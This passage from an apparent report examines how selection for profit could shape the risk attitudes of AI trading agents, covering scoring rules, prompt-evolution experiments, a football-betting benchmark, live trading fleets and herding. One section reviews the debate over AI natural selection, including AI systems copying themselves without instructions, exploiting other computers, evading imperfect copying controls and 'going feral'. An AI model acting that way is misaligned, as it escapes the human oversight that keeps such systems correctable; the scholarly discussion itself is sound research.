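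In Brookins and colleagues' own experiment, subjects could pay for evidence before making a forecast. They gathered more evidence with competition than without it when they knew nothing about their rivals, but less when they could see both what their rivals did and how well they scored.

### Remedies and their costs

Waiting for longer track records removes agents that fail often, but delays copying good ones. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) proves that the number of events needed to reliably pick a nearly best forecaster grows at least in proportion to log(n)/ε², where n is the number of candidates and ε is the acceptable shortfall in accuracy. Halving the acceptable shortfall therefore quadruples this minimum, while squaring the number of candidates only doubles it. Rare disasters take much longer to show up. If a bet has a 1% chance of total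 loss each round and otherwise beats cash, a firm that copies the top tenth of agents has to wait about 230 rounds between reviews to stop the bet from spreading, or about 19 years at one round a month.

**Scoring by the logarithm of wealth.** The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no winning streak can make up for ruin. But ranking agents by log wealth gives the same order as ranking them by wealth, so the same ten gamblers come out on top. MacKay's tournament switched to a logarithmic score after 2014, and some players still went all-in near the end and finished on minus infinity. He points out that forecasters will report what they believe only if their reward is proportional to the score, because a prize for passing a threshold or coming first encourages gambling again.

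The firm could instead average the log wealth of all copies of a type. After one round of the 0.4 coin, about 30 of the 50 gamblers are broke, so the type's average is minus infinity. This measure is too strict if the risks are independent and the bet is good. With separate 0.6 coins, it would favour the Kelly stake, although the all-in stake makes a type's pooled money grow faster.

Taking the logarithm of the copies' combined wealth avoids this problem. One round of all-in betting then scores about ln 1.2 = 0.18 on separate 0.6 coins and ln 0.8 = −0.22 on separate 0.4 coins. A total loss on a shared coin still scores minus infinity, but until that loss happens, a type whose copies all run the same hidden risk will have an excellent score.

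If the firm copies agents in proportion to their wealth, the expected share of 0.4-coin gamblers falls from 50% to 44% after one round and about 25% after five. The share takes 21 rounds to fall below 1%, so the firm pays for many more bad bets than if it ranked agents strictly over a long enough record. Proportional copying still favours risk-neutral agents when risks are independent.

Witkowski and colleagues propose a lottery in which better scores bring better odds of winning. With two forecasters and one event, each has a 50% chance plus half the difference between their scores, where a score is 1 minus the squared error. Neither can improve its odds by exaggerating. (Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores would not work, because that sum depends on the outcome and rewards forecasters for leaning towards unlikely events.)

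Suppose an event has a true chance of 80% and two forecasters report 80% and 90%. The lottery picks the more accurate forecaster 50.5% of the time, compared with 20% if the higher score always wins. For many independent events, Witkowski and colleagues hold one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most. If every event were like this one, it would take about 10,000 events to pick the better forecaster with 84% reliability. Adding up scores would take about 64 events if the forecasts were honest, but that method gives forecasters a reason to misreport.

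**Carrying losses forward.** When a firm deletes a failed agent, it also removes the loss from the record it uses to choose the next generation. It could instead keep one account for each line of agents, including every deleted copy. After one round of the 0.4 coin, the gamblers' account would show about $40 of the original $50, while the cash holders' would still show $50. The gamblers' account has a 10% chance of showing at least $50, so one round is not always enough.

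Hedge funds have a similar rule, the high-water mark, under which a manager earns no performance fee until the fund has recovered its past losses. The rule no longer protects the investor once the fund closes. The investment association CAIA gives the example of an investor whose $100 falls to $80 before the fund shuts. The investor moves the $80 to another fund, which gains 25%, returning the balance to $100. The second manager then takes a $4 fee, although the investor has made nothing overall.

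Bendavid, Birru and Rossi, in *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees*, estimate that over 22 years hedge funds collected about 50% of their investors' overall profits in incentive fees, although the contractual rate averaged about 20%. They attribute the gap to fees that rise with gains but do not fall with losses, investors who chase high returns, and funds that close while below their high-water mark.

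Trading agents could escape their losses in the same way if the firm treated every altered copy as a new line with a clean account. If altered copies inherit the account instead, a copy that is really better than its parent still starts with the parent's losses, and the firm may delete it before it has earned them back.

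## Evolution of AI agents in simulated markets

A firm has to decide what defines a type of AI trading agent before it can say whether an altered copy is the same type as its parent. The defining feature could be the model's weights (the numbers a developer sets when training it), the system prompt, or the tool setup (the software that supplies prices, places orders and limits what the agent can do). A developer's fleet of agents can also act as one type if investors move money between fleets.

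### What a firm can copy

Which of the earlier results would apply depends on who does the copying and where each copy's money comes from.

| Type | Who copies it | Source of a copy's capital | Result that would apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, and users who adopt the model | Each user | Robson's formula: risk neutrality towards independent risks, logarithmic caution towards shared ones |
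| System prompt, with proportional copying | The firm that runs the agents | The parent's winnings | Under shared risk, log utility beats other attitudes that breed true, but loses to a prompt that gives its copies a good spread of attitudes |
| System prompt, with top-performer selection | The firm | A fresh balance | Bets that lose money on average can spread |
| System prompt that changes with the agent's results | The firm, along with what the agent has learned | Either of the above | Heller and Robson's inherited luck, which favours long shots with very large prizes |
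| Tool setup with a limit on stakes | The developer | Any | Selection acts on the limit instead of the agent's attitude, wherever the limit binds |
| Fleet that regularly redivides its money | Investors | The common pool | All-in betting grows fastest on good bets with independent risks |
| Fleet whose accounts keep their own winnings | Investors or users | Each account | The Kelly rule, account by account |

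The entry for weights assumes that users adopt a model in proportion to the average results of everyone who runs it. If they instead adopt whichever model tops a ranking, the results on top-performer selection apply. According to *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), researchers mostly evaluate trading agents by profit leaderboard rank after a few hours or days, so short track records are already common.

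The same paper gives DX Terminal Pro as an example of a fleet without a common pool. DX Terminal Pro ran 3,505 accounts for 21 days in February and March 2026. Each account was an agent that traded its user's own cryptocurrency in a market of twelve tokens. The agents all used the same model, Qwen3-235B, and the same tools, but their users chose the settings and wrote the strategy text. Because the money was not pooled, each account's wealth compounded separately from that of its thousands of near-copies.

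The paper also concludes that the software around the model determined how the agents behaved, which makes it harder to say what selection would act on. Suppose this software stops any agent from staking more than 20% of its wealth on the even-money coin that wins 60% of the time. Agents with ρ of 0, 0.5 and 1 then all stake 20% and grow at the same rate, so selection does not favour any of them over the others. It could still favour fleets with a better limit.

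Copies of one model can also fail together. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) extends Brennan and Lo's model of inherited probabilities to AI lineages whose members share weights, infrastructure and computing resources. The inherited trait is alignment rather than risk attitude. An aligned copy uses some of its resources to help people, while a self-directed copy uses all of them to replicate itself. After a failure that affects the whole lineage, people may prefer to restore the copies that helped them.

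Suppose failures occur in one period out of ten. A self-directed copy leaves 2 successors in a normal period and none after a failure, while an aligned copy leaves 1.5 in a normal period and 1 after a failure. The lineage then grows fastest, by a factor of 1.55 a period, when 40% of its copies are aligned. A fully aligned lineage would grow by a factor of 1.44, and one with no aligned copies would die out at the first failure.

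This advantage disappears if people restore both kinds equally, because a self-directed copy then leaves at least as many successors in every period. It also disappears if the copies can restore themselves well enough. Lo and Zhao derive how accurately people must target their help, and the maximum capacity for self-restoration, for the advantage to persist.

A mixture of aligned and self-directed copies protects a lineage the same way a mixture of cautious and bold members does. An AI developer can produce such a mixture more easily than a population of animals can, for example by giving copies of one model different prompts.

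Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models systems that write their own successors while humans decide how much computing power each one gets. A lineage's long-run success is the geometric mean, across generations, of its members' average fitness within each generation. Robson's formula also averages within generations first and then across them, but in Harris's model the generations differ because the designs change, not because of luck.

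In this model, a successor can be completely unlike its parent, and Harris shows that average fitness can then fall, even towards zero. Average fitness converges to the highest reachable level if fitness is bounded and every system has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of successors just like itself. The earlier results about competing risk attitudes need a similar condition, because an attitude cannot spread if it is lost at the next redesign.

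### Two markets for arithmetic

In the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, an agent's type was its system prompt. All agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended reasoning switched off. Each population of 20 agents played 25 rounds. In every round, all agents got the same problem, which was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer also cost 500 units. In the token market, errors cost nothing, but the agent paid one unit for every token it wrote (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). To break even, an agent had to be right 80% of the time in the accuracy market, or use no more than 100 tokens a round in the token market. The first agents were right 37% of the time and used about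 310 tokens, so in either market they lost a little over 200 units a round on average.

When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it by having the same model rewrite, "with variation", a prompt from the five survivors with the highest profit per round. The rewriting instructions did not mention profit or accuracy. The experimenters ran each market ten times. They also ran ten populations in a neutral condition without payments, where each round they replaced two random agents with rewritten copies of other random agents.

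| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lines left, out of 20 | Final agents from the largest line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, where errors carried no penalty. The model does this kind of arithmetic much better when it writes out its working. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82, so copying the agents that used the fewest tokens also meant copying inaccurate ones. One late prompt in the token market included the line "You are a silent calculator", and another included "Silence is mandatory". Late prompts in the accuracy market instructed agents to work step by step and check their calculations.

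The agents could not have planned any of this, because they had no memory and got no feedback. A firm that selected trading agents for low running costs might also change their attitude to risk unintentionally, if running costs and risk attitude are correlated in the model it uses. The experiment gives no evidence on whether they are.

The neutral condition is important because rewriting can change prompts in a consistent direction without any selection. Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points in the neutral condition, about half the rise in the accuracy market. With only ten runs, the neutral rise was not statistically significant, but Pilgrim and colleagues say they cannot rule out some bias towards more elaborate prompts. Compared with the neutral runs, the accuracy market ended with significantly higher accuracy, and the token market ended with significantly lower accuracy and token use.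 The accuracy market's higher token use could be due to chance. An experiment on risk would need the same control, since a model asked to rewrite trading prompts might make them steadily more cautious or bolder regardless of what the agents earned.

Even without selection, the neutral populations lost two thirds of their founding lines by chance. In eight of the ten token runs, every agent at the end descended from a single founder. If each of the 20 founders had started with a different risk attitude and passed it on unchanged, most of those attitudes would have disappeared within 25 rounds in all three conditions.

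### What the arithmetic markets leave out

The experiment did not test risk attitudes. It also did not test the results on markets with responsive prices, because its agents did not trade with one another and one agent's success never changed the prices another faced. The experimenters used only one model and adjusted the rewriting instructions, population size and number of rounds in a pilot, so the speed of change could be quite different with other models or settings.

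Agents were copied by rank, which can favour those with variable results, and profit was measured over very short track records. In the accuracy market, a new agent that got its first answer right earned 100 units a round, the highest possible profit. An agent with 24 right answers and one wrong one earned 80 units a round, so it ranked below the newcomer.

New agents also brought new money, which no line of agents had to earn. On average, a run of the token market added about 48 agents after the start, each with 1,000 units. Together they brought in more than twice the 20,000 units that the whole population started with.

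Gamblers would not necessarily take over if the agents could bet, because Pilgrim and colleagues removed only bankrupt agents, whereas the trading firm in the earlier example deleted everyone outside the top ten. Suppose ten of the 20 agents hold cash, and each of the other ten bets all its money every round on its own coin toss, which doubles the money with probability 0.4 and otherwise loses it. Agents that lose are bankrupt, and copies keep their parent's attitude to risk.

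After one round, about four gamblers are still solvent. There is a 63% chance that fewer than five are, and then cash holders take at least one of the top five places and can be copied to replace the losers. On average, the number of cash holders rises from 10 to about 11.8 in the first round. This number can never fall, because cash holders never go bankrupt, so they eventually take over.

The same would happen even if the coin were a good bet, as long as taking it risked ruin. If agents were charged each round, as with the token fee, holding cash would protect them only until their balances ran out. The rule for removing agents can therefore matter as much as the rule for copying them.

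### Trading agents that change with their results

As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have let stake size or risk attitude evolve in a population of language-model agents. Several systems have some of the parts such an experiment would need.

In *Economy of Minds* (2026), agents work on tasks together, gaining wealth when they contribute to a success and losing it through unhelpful actions or long inactivity. The system periodically makes altered copies of wealthy agents. It deletes agents whose wealth falls below zero and usually replaces each with an altered version of itself. A new agent always wins the first auction it is eligible for, so its prompt gets at least one trial.

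Wealth builds up over time in this system, so it reflects a longer record than profit per round does. But a bankrupt agent can be replaced by a corrected version of itself. If such a system traded, a reckless agent might return more careful because the model had rewritten its prompt, without any selection against recklessness.

*EvolveTrade* (2026) periodically rewrites a trading agent's system prompt, including its instructions on risk management and how to divide the portfolio, using records of the agent's tool use and realised returns. The revised prompts gave better risk-adjusted results than fixed ones in several kinds of market and with two models. This is learning rather than selection, because only one agent's prompt changes and no population competes. Selection would begin if a firm ran many such agents and copied the successful ones along with what they had learned.

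*MadEvolve* (2026) applies evolution to trading programs. Language models rewrite the code, and the system scores each version by its profit minus an estimate of what it would lose by moving the price with its own trades. The paper treats this deduction as a substitute for the Sharpe ratio (excess return divided by its variability), which is usually used to discourage risk. But the deduction can miss large risks, since an all-in bet on a heavily traded asset may barely move its price and still ruin the bettor. The language models also received limits on position size, so the search could not choose stakes freely.

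### Breeding or natural selection

Researchers create selection on purpose in laboratory experiments, but it is disputed whether AI systems face similar selection elsewhere. Hendrycks (2023) began the current debate with *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, arguing that natural selection acts on any systems that compete and vary, and that selfish species usually have an advantage over altruistic ones. The most successful AI agents would then probably have undesirable traits, and humans could lose control of their future to them.

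In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Breeding dogs for meekness also meets the conditions, and it produces the opposite of selfishness. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. People decide which AI models to develop, release and withdraw, and they try to remove those that seem deceitful or power-seeking.

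Boudry and Friederich add that AI systems often change in large, deliberate steps and borrow features from rival lines, so their descent does not form the neat branching tree of most animal evolution. They do not claim that domesticated systems are safe, since a military could breed AI for lethality. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be a grave danger if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources, and they call this "going feral".

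*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich. It argues that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive and sycophantic instead of domineering, and that the real danger is chatbots that reinforce vulnerable people's unrealistic beliefs.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments. But they find the comparison with domestic animals much less reassuring. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives their main reasons. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may help it escape, whereas farmers bred animals for traits such as coat or milk that did not. Any imperfect control over copying also selects for AI that can get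 around it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Müller and colleagues therefore want central and complete human control over the reproduction of AI systems.

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that decades of selection have made chess programs far better than any grandmaster but no harder to control. Müller and colleagues had also objected that nobody controls copying centrally, since anyone can download a model's weights, and users, hobbyists and competitors all choose what to copy. Boudry answers that crops and dogs also had thousands of breeders with no central plan. Because those breeders wanted different things, they produced many kinds of dog, so a variety of selectors makes it less likely that all AI systems will evolve towards one selfish type.

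Boudry accepts that some AI systems will probably copy themselves in the wild one day and that they would be hard to eradicate. He predicts a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than a catastrophe.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because breeders can judge a very complex system only by its behaviour, and such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. (A firm that judges trading agents by their returns can likewise miss the risk in bets that nearly always win.) They also cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They do not attribute this ability to evolution, but they think it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

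In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that breeders may see only outward behaviour, but notes that dog breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. Boudry distrusts general appeals to precaution because banning a technology has downsides too, but supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) call for measurable thresholds because regulators will otherwise struggle to apply the distinction between breeding and open ecosystems.

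Some warnings about AI evolution do not blame selfishness. Pilgrim and colleagues list one such warning, a 2026 paper by Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao titled *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*.

The disagreement about selfishness matters little for the trading firm, because the firm controls all the copying of its agents, which makes them domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense. Selection for profit can still change the agents' attitude to risk without anyone intending it, much as the token market made its agents inaccurate.

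## How AI agents take risks in betting and trading

Selection for profit can change the risk attitudes of a firm's agents only if the agents differ in how much risk they take and their copies inherit these differences. How fast each type of agent then grows depends on whether its copies lose money at the same time. The evidence comes from a simulated football season, two fleets of trading agents and simulated markets with many AI traders.

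### A season of football bets

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models as football bettors. Each agent started with £220 and bet through the 2023–24 English Premier League season, one matchday at a time, at bookmakers' real odds. It had thirty years of match results to learn from, and it wrote its own programs to forecast matches and choose stakes. Its task was to maximise the money's long-run growth. The benchmark scored each matchday by the change in the logarithm of wealth, which the Kelly rule maximises on average. Each model played the season five times.

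| Model | Mean return | Best run | Worst run | Runs that lost everything | Log loss above the market's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 | 0.080 |

No model made money on average. Three of the 25 runs made a profit and six lost everything. The last column uses log loss to compare the agents' forecasts with those implied by the odds. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so higher is worse. Every model's forecasts were worse than the market's, and the models with the worst forecasts lost the most. Grady and colleagues conclude that poor forecasting was the main cause of the losses and that poor control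 of stakes often made them worse.

An agent that forecasts worse than the market usually has no edge, so its Kelly stake is zero. The bookmakers also kept a margin of about 5%, so a bet at otherwise accurate odds returned about 95 pence in the pound on average. The rules required at least one bet per matchday, but it could be as small as a penny. Most of the larger bets therefore probably exceeded the Kelly stake, whatever the agents' attitudes to risk.

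A person with two years' experience with football models, who had a week to build one, placed only 39 bets and finished 5.1% ahead. The agents placed between 115 and 360 bets per season, depending on the AI model. The human result could be luck, since that bettor's own forecasts implied a 38% chance of losing money. These results come from one season and from AI models of early 2026, so they are weak evidence of how well a stronger model would forecast.

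### Bad forecasts, faulty code and a taste for risk

A bad forecast can make a cautious agent look bold. For the season's first match, a Claude Opus 4.6 agent gave Burnley, a newly promoted team, a 40.1% chance of beating the champions, Manchester City, while the odds implied 12.5%. A winning bet paid eight times the stake, so the Kelly stake for a 40.1% chance was 31.5% of the agent's money, or £69. The agent's program staked a quarter of that, £17, and lost it.

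This agent's quarter-Kelly betting was cautious if its own forecast was right. When edges are small, an agent with risk-aversion coefficient ρ stakes about 1/ρ of the Kelly amount, so quarter-Kelly betting resembles ρ = 4. But if the bookmakers' odds were right, the agent should not have bet at all. It later mixed those odds into its forecasts and almost broke even for the season.

Faulty execution caused other large bets. In seven of the 25 runs, the agent wrote code to calculate Kelly stakes but never used it. One Kimi K2.5 agent staked 98% of its money on a single match because it sent a garbled command, which would look like extreme gambling to someone who saw only its bets.

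A simple staking rule can also change how much risk an agent takes without anyone intending it. One Gemini 3.1 Pro agent bet a flat £10 each time and went bankrupt. That stake was 4.5% of its starting money, but it would be 25% once the agent was down to £40. Another Gemini agent calculated its stakes as though it always had £200, so they did not grow with its winnings. It finished 33.7% ahead.

Only a few decisions look like a taste for risk. One Gemini agent set its program to accept bets that it expected to lose up to 10% on average, which meets the definition of risk seeking. It may have been looking for something to bet on, although a one-penny bet would have satisfied the rules. A Kimi agent overrode its own Kelly calculation and staked everything on its final bet. A loss could not affect later bets because there were none, but an agent with logarithmic utility would still have refused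 to risk everything. Two runs out of 25 are too few to attribute a taste for risk to either model.

### Whether copies bet alike

Runs of the same model often used different staking rules. One GLM-5 agent staked a fixed 5% of its money, while others used quarter-Kelly or full Kelly stakes. One GPT-5.4 agent staked 8% at a time. Another found it could not beat the market and made penny bets on 60% of matchdays. Copying a model's weights would therefore not reliably copy its attitude to risk, because each new agent would write its own betting program.

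A firm could instead copy the program, and the copy would have exactly the same staking rule. But an agent that can edit its program may change the rule. One Claude Opus 4.6 agent cut its stakes from 25% to 15% of the Kelly amount after a series of losses.

The five runs of each model also ended very differently because the agents chose different bets and stakes, although all of them could bet on the same matches. This variation is good for a type of agent with many copies, but it makes a single run a poor guide to the type.

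If a firm had ranked the 25 runs by profit and copied the top three, it would have chosen one run each from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The other four Gemini runs lost 91% on average. Even the best run depended on luck, since it made about £75 over the season and a single bet at odds of 10 made a £78 profit.

The Gemini run may have succeeded partly because its agent retrained its forecasts every day, which no other Gemini agent did. If so, copying its program could be worthwhile even if copying the model's weights was not. But we can't tell this advantage from luck after only one good season.

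### Settings and prompts in two live fleets

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* has better evidence on whether people can assign an agent an attitude to risk. It covers DX Terminal Pro, the fleet of 3,505 accounts described earlier, and DXAP, a second fleet that the same company ran from June to August 2026. Between 91 and 117 DXAP agents were active at a time. Most traded with simulated money at live prices, and a few traded with real money.

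Users of both fleets wrote a strategy in plain words and set five sliders from 1 to 5, including one for risk tolerance and one for how often to trade. The DXAP agents traded perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader take a position larger than the money backing it. Leverage is the ratio of the position to that money. At five times leverage, a price move of about 20% against the trader uses up the money, and the exchange closes the position, which is called liquidation.

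Each step up the risk slider went with an increase of about 0.4 in leverage, or 1.7 from the lowest setting to the highest. When users named a leverage in their strategy text, the agents followed it closely, with a rank correlation of 0.84 between the leverage named and the leverage used. A person can therefore set at least one part of an agent's risk taking through words or settings, and a firm can copy that part by copying those words or settings.

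Differences between agents accounted for 60% of the variation in leverage. These differences are very unlikely to have come from the model, because 86 of the 91 agents active on one date in July ran on the same one, qwen3.7-plus. With so little variation in models, the data provide little evidence of how much the model matters. It could have set the general level of leverage, while users' settings moved individual agents above or below that level. Users also chose these settings themselves, so bold users may have differed from cautious ones in other ways that affected their agents.

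When strategy text conflicted with the sliders in the DX Terminal Pro fleet, the sliders limited the text's effect. Agents with the lowest activity setting and insistent strategy text traded on 4.0% of their turns, compared with 1.5% for others, but the slider still kept their rate low. In the DXAP fleet, strategy text often overrode the slider for trading frequency. The same written instruction can therefore produce different behaviour when a firm copies it into other software.

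Deleting an instruction may not remove its effect. One DXAP agent took 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and still cited it three weeks later. If a firm copies an agent's stored notes along with its prompt, the new agent can take on an attitude to risk that is no longer in the prompt.

Grady and colleagues' benchmark gives weaker evidence on the effect of instructions. They gave three more Claude Opus 4.6 agents the experts' marking scheme for betting strategies, which rewards fractional Kelly stakes. These agents lost 0.7% on average, compared with 11.2% in the original five runs. The scheme also covered forecasting, so the improvement may not come from the stakes, and the three runs could have been lucky.

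### Stable leverage, unstable choices

The DXAP agents' typical leverage did not change with market volatility. The company sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by how volatile the asset's price had been. Typical volatility was 5.7 times as high in the most volatile group as in the calmest, but median leverage was five in every group.

| | Calmest sixth of positions | Wildest sixth |
|---|---|---|
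| Typical hourly price movement | 0.31% | 1.75% |
| Median leverage | 5 | 5 |
| Median position size | $3,500 | $5,000 |
| Positions ending in liquidation | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| Median return | −0.11% | −0.98% |

For a given expected return, the Kelly stake is inversely proportional to the variance of returns, so a 5.7-fold rise in volatility should cut the stake to about 3% of its former size. The DXAP agents instead took larger positions, and a typical hourly price movement was worth about $88 in the most volatile group and $11 in the least volatile. An agent with any constant ρ above zero would have cut its positions unless it expected much higher returns from the more volatile assets. A single ρ therefore describes these agents poorly, even though their leverage hardly changed.

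Agents that followed price trends and had the frequency slider at its maximum held about 11% of the positions but accounted for 62% of the liquidations. This implies that about 18% of their positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.4% of other agents' positions. Trend-following agents with a lower frequency setting had no liquidations in 411 positions. A firm that checked only the risk slider to find reckless agents would have missed this pattern.

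Asking agents to think about the danger did not help. In 45% of cases, agents stated how far the price could move before liquidation, but they chose the same stakes as agents that did not state it. They were also liquidated more often, 5.8% compared with 1.2%. The company thinks stating the distance was a sign of an aggressive strategy, so the statement itself may not have caused the extra liquidations.

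Limits in the trading software worked better. The company estimated that automatically closing every position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39% of the position. About 60% of the benefit came from positions that had ended in liquidation. None of the 16 exit rules the company tried would have made the fleet profitable.

Agents were much less consistent about what to trade than about how much leverage to use. The company replayed each recorded market situation three times and required the models to trade. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of situations, and two versions of Qwen 3.7 did so in roughly 90–95%. These changes had no measurable effect on the quality of the choices, which was about the same as picking at random.

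The replay did not test whether stakes were equally unstable. But together with the steady leverage in the live fleet, its results suggest that copies can inherit how boldly to bet without all making the same bet, which is close to the case of separate coins.

Luck also dominated the rankings. An agent's rank in one period had almost no correlation with its rank in the next (0.018). In three comparisons, the company ran identical agents on schedules 15 minutes apart, so a firm that copied the winner of each pair would have been selecting on start time. One pair ended at −$88 and +$21, another at +$17 and −$38, and the third at +$9 and −$75.

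### Herding among copies

Agents that decide separately can quickly end up making the same trades. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of DX Terminal Pro's 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within an hour. Over the 21 days, the company counted 3,878 occasions when at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes of one another, about 185 a day. The accounts' portfolios also became more similar.

These agents chose among only twelve tokens, whereas the DXAP agents had about a hundred assets. The replay also forced models to trade when they might have preferred to do nothing. Copies probably make different choices when no option stands out and the same choice when one does. An unstable choice in a replay is therefore weak evidence that copies will act independently in a crisis.

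Agents running on different models could still crowd into the same assets if they all saw the same list of top risers. DXAP agents saw a list of the three assets that had risen most, and they chose the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not listed. The company treats this as its one clear causal result because assets on either side of the cut-off were otherwise similar.

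Even with herding, the DX Terminal Pro accounts had different results. The median account ended with about half its money and 16% made a profit, while users as a group withdrew 92% of the cryptocurrency they had deposited. A few large winners could explain the gap between the median and the total, but so could large accounts that traded little. Nearly all trades took place within five minutes of trades in the opposite direction, so the accounts were often on both sides of the market.

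### Agreement between different models

A firm might try to reduce shared risk by using several models. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested how differently models behave by giving seven of them the same 64 trading situations. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then measured how closely the remaining parts moved together.

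Let σ² be the variance of one agent's remaining trades and c the average correlation between agents. The variance of the average over N agents is

σ² × [c + (1 − c)/N].

The second term shrinks as more agents join, but the first does not. Ross and colleagues reported a variance of 0.021 for one model and a floor of 0.010, which makes c about 0.48. Twenty such agents would reduce the variance to about 0.011, and adding thousands more would make little difference.

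The correlation was higher between more capable models, while having the same developer made no significant difference. The 21 pairs came from only seven models, so the statistical evidence is weaker than it would be with 21 independent pairs. Ross and colleagues also averaged five answers from each model before comparing models, which removes much of the randomness in individual answers. Single decisions by live agents should therefore be less correlated than these averages.

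Suppose many copies bet on the 0.6 even-money coin, their profits had a correlation of 0.48, and their owner pooled the money after every round. A standard approximation gives a best stake of about 40%, twice the lone bettor's Kelly stake. Adding more copies would not raise it further. Ross and colleagues measured this correlation between trades rather than profits, so the example is only an illustration.

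### When agreement helps

Correlated behaviour can be useful if the agents are right. Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one asset whose true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The agents in each simulation were copies of a single model. They saw a noisy estimate of the true value and traded alongside others who bought and sold at random. For all three models tested, the price stayed closer to the true value as the copies' share of the market grew.

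The agents then received eight comments each round claiming that the estimate of the true value was 25–30% too high. When agents made up the whole market, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the error with random traders alone. Every trade had pushed the price towards the true value when the comments were neutral, but with misleading comments the share of trades that did so fell to 68% for the Gemini model, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

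The misleading comments also told agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment shows what happens when many agents follow the same bad advice, a stronger condition than reading the same gloomy news. Still, having many copies could not protect them, because they all read the same comments.

The simulation measured pricing errors but did not track which agents gained or lost share. Copies that agree may all make money when the signal is right, and their agreement can also help the market, but they share the risk of all losing together when the signal is wrong.

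### Cautious rules that sell together

Agents can create a shared risk even if each one is careful. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates agents that manage savings for many clients. The agents follow fixed rules instead of running on language models, but Kohli bases the correlation between their views on the results of Ross and colleagues. When one AI provider serves 80% of clients, the average of the agents' views varies about as much as the average of two independent investors' views would, however many clients there are. Ten equal providers would raise the equivalent number of independent investors only to about three.

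Yet using more providers did not reduce the worst market-wide falls that the agents caused. Disagreements about individual shares mostly lead agents to sell one share and buy another, which barely changes the market as a whole. Large falls came from automatic rules for limiting risk. Half of the agents reduced their holdings when volatility rose above a target, and 30% halved their holdings after a 15% loss.

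An agent with a constant ρ above zero would normally reduce its position when volatility rises. This caution endangers all the agents if many of them use the same estimate of volatility, because they all sell at once, which pushes prices down and raises volatility further. The DXAP agents made the opposite mistake and ignored volatility until liquidations closed their positions.

Kohli tried several ways of making the agents' actions less alike. The table shows how these methods changed the agents' contribution to falls in the worst 1% of five-day periods.

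| Change | Effect on the worst falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers | no measurable change |
| Advice tailored more closely to each client | +6% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| Different volatility targets, loss limits and ways of measuring volatility | −52% |
| The last two changes, plus a limit on trading in busy periods | −63% |

The fourth change gives agents something like a spread of risk attitudes. This spread helps because agents that sell at different times move prices less, whereas Heller and Nehama's helps because agents cannot divide their stakes. A firm with a large share of a market could therefore benefit from varied agents even if each one can stake any amount.

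The damage depended on how fast the market fell. When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with agents managing 10% of the market, the largest fall deepened from about 40% to 48%. In a replay of the slower 2008 fall, the agents sold early and began buying before the bottom, and the market fell no further than it had without them. These figures depend on simulated price effects, since data on AI-managed wealth at this scale do not yet exist.

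Kohli also argues that similar views cause crowding in individual shares. But spreading clients over more providers reduced this crowding by 5% at most, and three of the four changes that Kohli measured were within the margin of error. Tailoring advice to clients had a clearer effect, reducing one measure of crowding by 10–15%. Giving agents different information or goals may therefore reduce crowding more than giving them different models.

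### The Bank of England's warnings

Bank of England officials have given similar warnings. FIN describes a 2024 speech in which Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that deep-learning trading agents could make markets brittle and highly correlated. Commons reports in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Hall told members of parliament in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI at the time, but that herding was a potential one. The Bank took much the same view in its April 2026 *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, though it expected the risks to increase, perhaps rapidly.

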